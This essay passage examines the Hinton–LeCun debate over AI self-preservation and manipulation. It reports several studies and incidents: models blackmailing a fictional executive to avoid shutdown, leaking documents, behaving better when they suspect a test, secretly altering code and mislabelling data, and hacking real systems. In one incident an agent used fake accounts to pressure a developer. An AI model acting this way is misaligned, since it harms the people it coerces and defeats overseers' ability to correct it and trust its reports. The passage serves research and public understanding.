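LeCun's best reply is that progress will be gradual. He told Fridman that there will be systems as smart as a cat or a parrot before any as smart as a person, and that engineers will learn to build guardrails along the way. The first manipulative systems should be clumsy, so people can learn from catching them. He also suggested in 2019 that if a machine were clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, an equally powerful machine could set them. He compared this to a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other judges whether they are real. Bengio, who helped invent that method, answered that such judges tend to be biased and that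 training against a fixed one doesn't work. The judge has to keep improving too, so people still need a way to find out what it has missed.

In March 2024, LeCun thought it would take at least a decade to get objective-driven systems working properly and to develop the other abilities he considers necessary, but companies are already using agents built on the language models he calls uncontrollable. He has been relaxed about that because he doesn't think such models are powerful enough to be a threat.

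### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" brought the two men's views closer together. The only case Hinton could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that the proposal was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. The Decoder reports that LeCun's guardrails included empathy as well as subservience to humans, and that he compared them to the instincts evolution gave parents to care for their young and sometimes defer to them.

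By then they agreed that intelligence alone will not make AI care about people, and that developers should build that concern in. This took LeCun beyond the comparison with horns, since he too thinks a machine needs drives that protect people, as well as lacking a drive to dominate.

They still disagreed about who should be in charge. LeCun wants AI to submit to people, but Hinton said at the same conference that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. In his analogy, the baby gets its way because the mother cares about it, even though she is more capable.

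Neither plan clearly rules out manipulation. Mothers often coax and distract small children, usually for their own good. A caring AI might talk people out of switching it off because it judged they would be worse off without it.

The proposals also differ on what happens if developers get the instinct slightly wrong. Hinton told the conference that most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This applies the subgoal argument to a goal that benefits people, and it fits Gallow's finding that agents lean towards keeping the desires they have. But a system with a faulty instinct might hold on to it just as firmly, and LeCun's plan depends on being able to correct it.

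A year later, Hinton and LeCun were describing AI agents in similar terms. In September 2026, Hinton said their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". After OpenAI's agents hacked another company, LeCun said such agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test AI), and called the incidents totally preventable. Hinton thinks a system concerned mainly with its task will treat people as obstacles when they get in its way.

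## Have AI systems manipulated people to avoid being switched off?

In tests, AI systems have often tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. AI agents have also put pressure on real people, in one case during a security test and in another outside any test, but those agents were trying to finish a task or get a piece of work accepted, not to stay switched on. How often this happens matters less to the dispute between Hinton and LeCun than where the motive came from, because LeCun says a machine will have such drives only if someone builds them in.

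### The blackmail test

The test Hinton cites comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic first ran it on one model, Claude Opus 4, and in June 2025 published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, as VentureBeat describes it, an AI agent works for a fictional company, where it can read the company's email and send messages without asking anyone. From the email it learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson will shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair.

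Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail Johnson in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

The study is much better evidence about motive than about skill at manipulation. Blackmail is manipulation, because it works by pressure, but it takes little skill, since anyone who holds a secret like Johnson's has an obvious threat to make. And because Johnson doesn't exist, the study could not show whether the threats would have worked. One model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, tried something subtler. It emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that it had made up.

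The reasoning that models wrote before acting often followed the subgoal argument closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical example, in which the agent's goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that it could not serve them if it was shut down, so it needed to prevent a shutdown, and that the affair gave it the most effective way to do so.

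The researchers also changed the scenario to find what triggered the behaviour. When the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs, even when they faced no threat of replacement. The subgoal argument predicts this, since leaking served the goal. But some models also resorted to blackmail when there was no conflict and the company was only replacing them with a better model that had the same goal. The replacement would have continued the work, so an agent with only that goal had little reason to resist. Some of the models distrusted their replacement, which still fits the subgoal argument. Others reasoned that "self-preservation is critical", which looks more like a motive in its own right.

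When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent. The models that still blackmailed Johnson did so despite being explicitly told not to.

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents will use technical means to avoid being shut down, but most of those tests do not involve persuading anyone.

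### Was it only a story?

The most common objection is that the scenario was rigged. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in the original test of Claude Opus 4, the model could realistically only accept its replacement or attempt blackmail, and that the researchers had encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its choice. The researchers largely accepted the criticism. They wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that permission barriers kept the AI systems of the time from doing such things. His co-author Benjamin Wright added that they had left out safeguards such as a person or a second AI monitoring what the agent sent.

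They still thought the results mattered, because models from competing companies with different training methods had behaved alike. The objection has also weakened since 2025, as companies have given agents more freedom. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a case that happened outside a test. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintains the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Nobody had limited the agent to two options, and it could have improved the code or worked on something else.

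Another objection is that the models were playing a part. The scenario, with its secret affair, deadline and threatened AI, resembled a thriller, and a network trained to continue text may have been continuing the story. Kutasov and colleagues more or less agree, and think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story. The Next Web (2026) replies that the harm is the same whether or not the AI was role-playing. That is true for the victim, who gets the same email either way, but role-play would make the behaviour harder to predict, because it would depend on whether a situation resembled a story in which machines turn on people.

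In a version of the test that asked models to judge whether the situation was real, Claude blackmailed Johnson 55.1 percent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and only 6.5 percent of the time when it thought it was being tested. This could count against role-play, since one might expect a model playing along with a fiction to blackmail more when it recognised the fiction. But characters in thrillers believe their situation is real, so a model playing one might say the same. The more worrying reading is that models behave better when they suspect a test, in which case tests will make them look safer than they are. The figures don't show which reading is right, because Claude sorted the runs itself, and the runs it judged real may have differed in other ways.

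### Where the motive came from

In July 2025, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton on stage about LeCun's view that people would have to design bad intentions into an AI. Hinton replied by tracing the blackmail to internet text. "It wasn't trained to do that", he said in the transcript published by Digital Watch. He also gave the subgoal argument as a separate reason for the motive, and said such systems would work out self-preservation for themselves rather than have it as an instinct.

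Anthropic came to put more weight on the training text than Hinton did. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's later training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, but decided that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, and none of it covered how to behave as an agent that uses tools. They think that in a situation the safety training had not covered, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI, which it had most likely learned from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation".

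Two of their experiments support this. In a similar test, which involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the character called Claude, so that a different name brought back older expectations. The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

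Reducing the behaviour with good stories does not prove that bad stories caused it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by changing the text used in pretraining. They trained four versions of a small language model that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their pretraining data. They then gave each version thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. The worse action would typically help an AI survive, gain resources or avoid a shutdown.

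| Text used in pretraining | Worse action chosen, questions matched to the added documents | Worse action chosen, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing what people had written about AI made the model choose the worse action less often, which is direct evidence that such writing contributes to the behavior. That writing ranges from novels to technical papers on the dangers of AI, so it includes warnings like Hinton's. But adding documents about badly behaved AIs, as about 1 percent of the training data, had little effect. The rate rose from 45 to 51 percent on questions that the documents had been written to match, and did not rise on the others. A model that picked at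 random would score 50 percent, so neither figure shows a preference for misbehaving. The examples of well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect.

Much of that effect remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples chose the worse action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. Even the version with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove from a model trained on many examples of it.

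A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported training a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on the same documents and then on mathematics and coding. The good and bad examples still made a difference on questions close to the documents, but not on most of the more realistic tests. A version of the blackmail test was a partial exception, since the model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. But both did at least as well as a model that had seen neither. If models simply copied the AIs they read about, the bad examples should have made blackmail more common.

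The case that AI systems absorb a self-protective motive from text is plausible but not strong, and it has more to do with stories about machines than with writing about human manipulation, such as Machiavelli's. None of these experiments removed that writing from the training text. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, a system can come to resist shutdown without being designed to and without working out that survival is a useful subgoal. LeCun answers the subgoal argument, but his account of where drives come from doesn't allow for one learned from text. He could fairly add that reluctance to be replaced falls far short of a drive to dominate.

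### Training it out

The same research also provides some of the best evidence for LeCun's view, because it shows that developers can change the motive. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation much like the one in the blackmail test and resisted it. Misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained the values behind its choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

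They got equally good results with conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This method used a small fraction of the text and cut misbehaviour to about zero. In one transcript, a model trained this way lists blackmail among its options, calls it manipulative and unethical, and decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders have the right to make that decision. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation.

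A model that thinks this way is close to the loyal staff member LeCun promised in 2023. But Anthropic did this in a way he didn't expect, by giving the kind of language model he calls uncontrollable more text and better reasons, without a hardwired objective.

It is unclear how far the improvement extends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations that resembled the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had been trained with the newer methods. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have looked equally safe. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape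 Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, agents from several developers secretly changed code, mislabelled data to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so the results cannot show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. They do show that a model can pass the blackmail test, or belong to a generation that does, and still have other problems.

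Newer models may also recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues tested models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data. Later models could have been trained on accounts of it. A blackmail rate of zero from one of them is harder to interpret, because Claude behaved much better in 2025 when it identified the scenario as a test.

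### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That autumn, Hinton said in an interview reported by Ma that OpenAI had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. He said the agents had learned to work together and had conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done. In an interview with Forlini a few days later, LeCun blamed the sandboxes rather than the agents.

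Hinton and LeCun could both be right about the attack itself. An instruction to exploit a flaw largely explains why agents would hack something, and a better sandbox would have contained the hacking. But an instruction to find a flaw does not include an instruction to mislead the people who gave it, so if Hinton has described the agents correctly, LeCun is too generous in saying they did "exactly what they've been asked to do". Lindsey offers Hinton some general support, writing that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. LeCun's claim that such incidents are totally preventable also looks optimistic. Ma reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which had happened after it added safeguards in response to the first.

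Anthropic's incidents fit LeCun's reading better, at least at first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so what Hinton says about OpenAI's agents does not hold for every agent that breaks out.

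But Anthropic also faulted its models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In an earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), the company had blamed its operational security, as LeCun would, but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", the second of which is very close to what Hinton fears.

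In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

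The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a flaw in the sandbox does not explain the incident. LeCun could reasonably call that poor oversight, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default. But nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger. It did so while working on a puzzle, with no shutdown to avoid, so the incident is evidence for Hinton's general view that AI systems manipulate people to complete tasks, but not for his specific claim that they do so to avoid being switched off. XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about newer models, which behaved better either because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

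If LeCun is right that the agents in the OpenAI attack were only doing what people had asked, then they attacked a real company without any drive to dominate. Russell made a similar point to him in 2019 about a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun can accept this and still deny that such accidents could wipe out humanity, since he expects better sandboxes and oversight to contain them. But then his argument that intelligence brings no wish for power doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task is safe. He has to rely on containment, which depends partly on people who decide what to let through, such as the developer whom Mythos 5 pressured.
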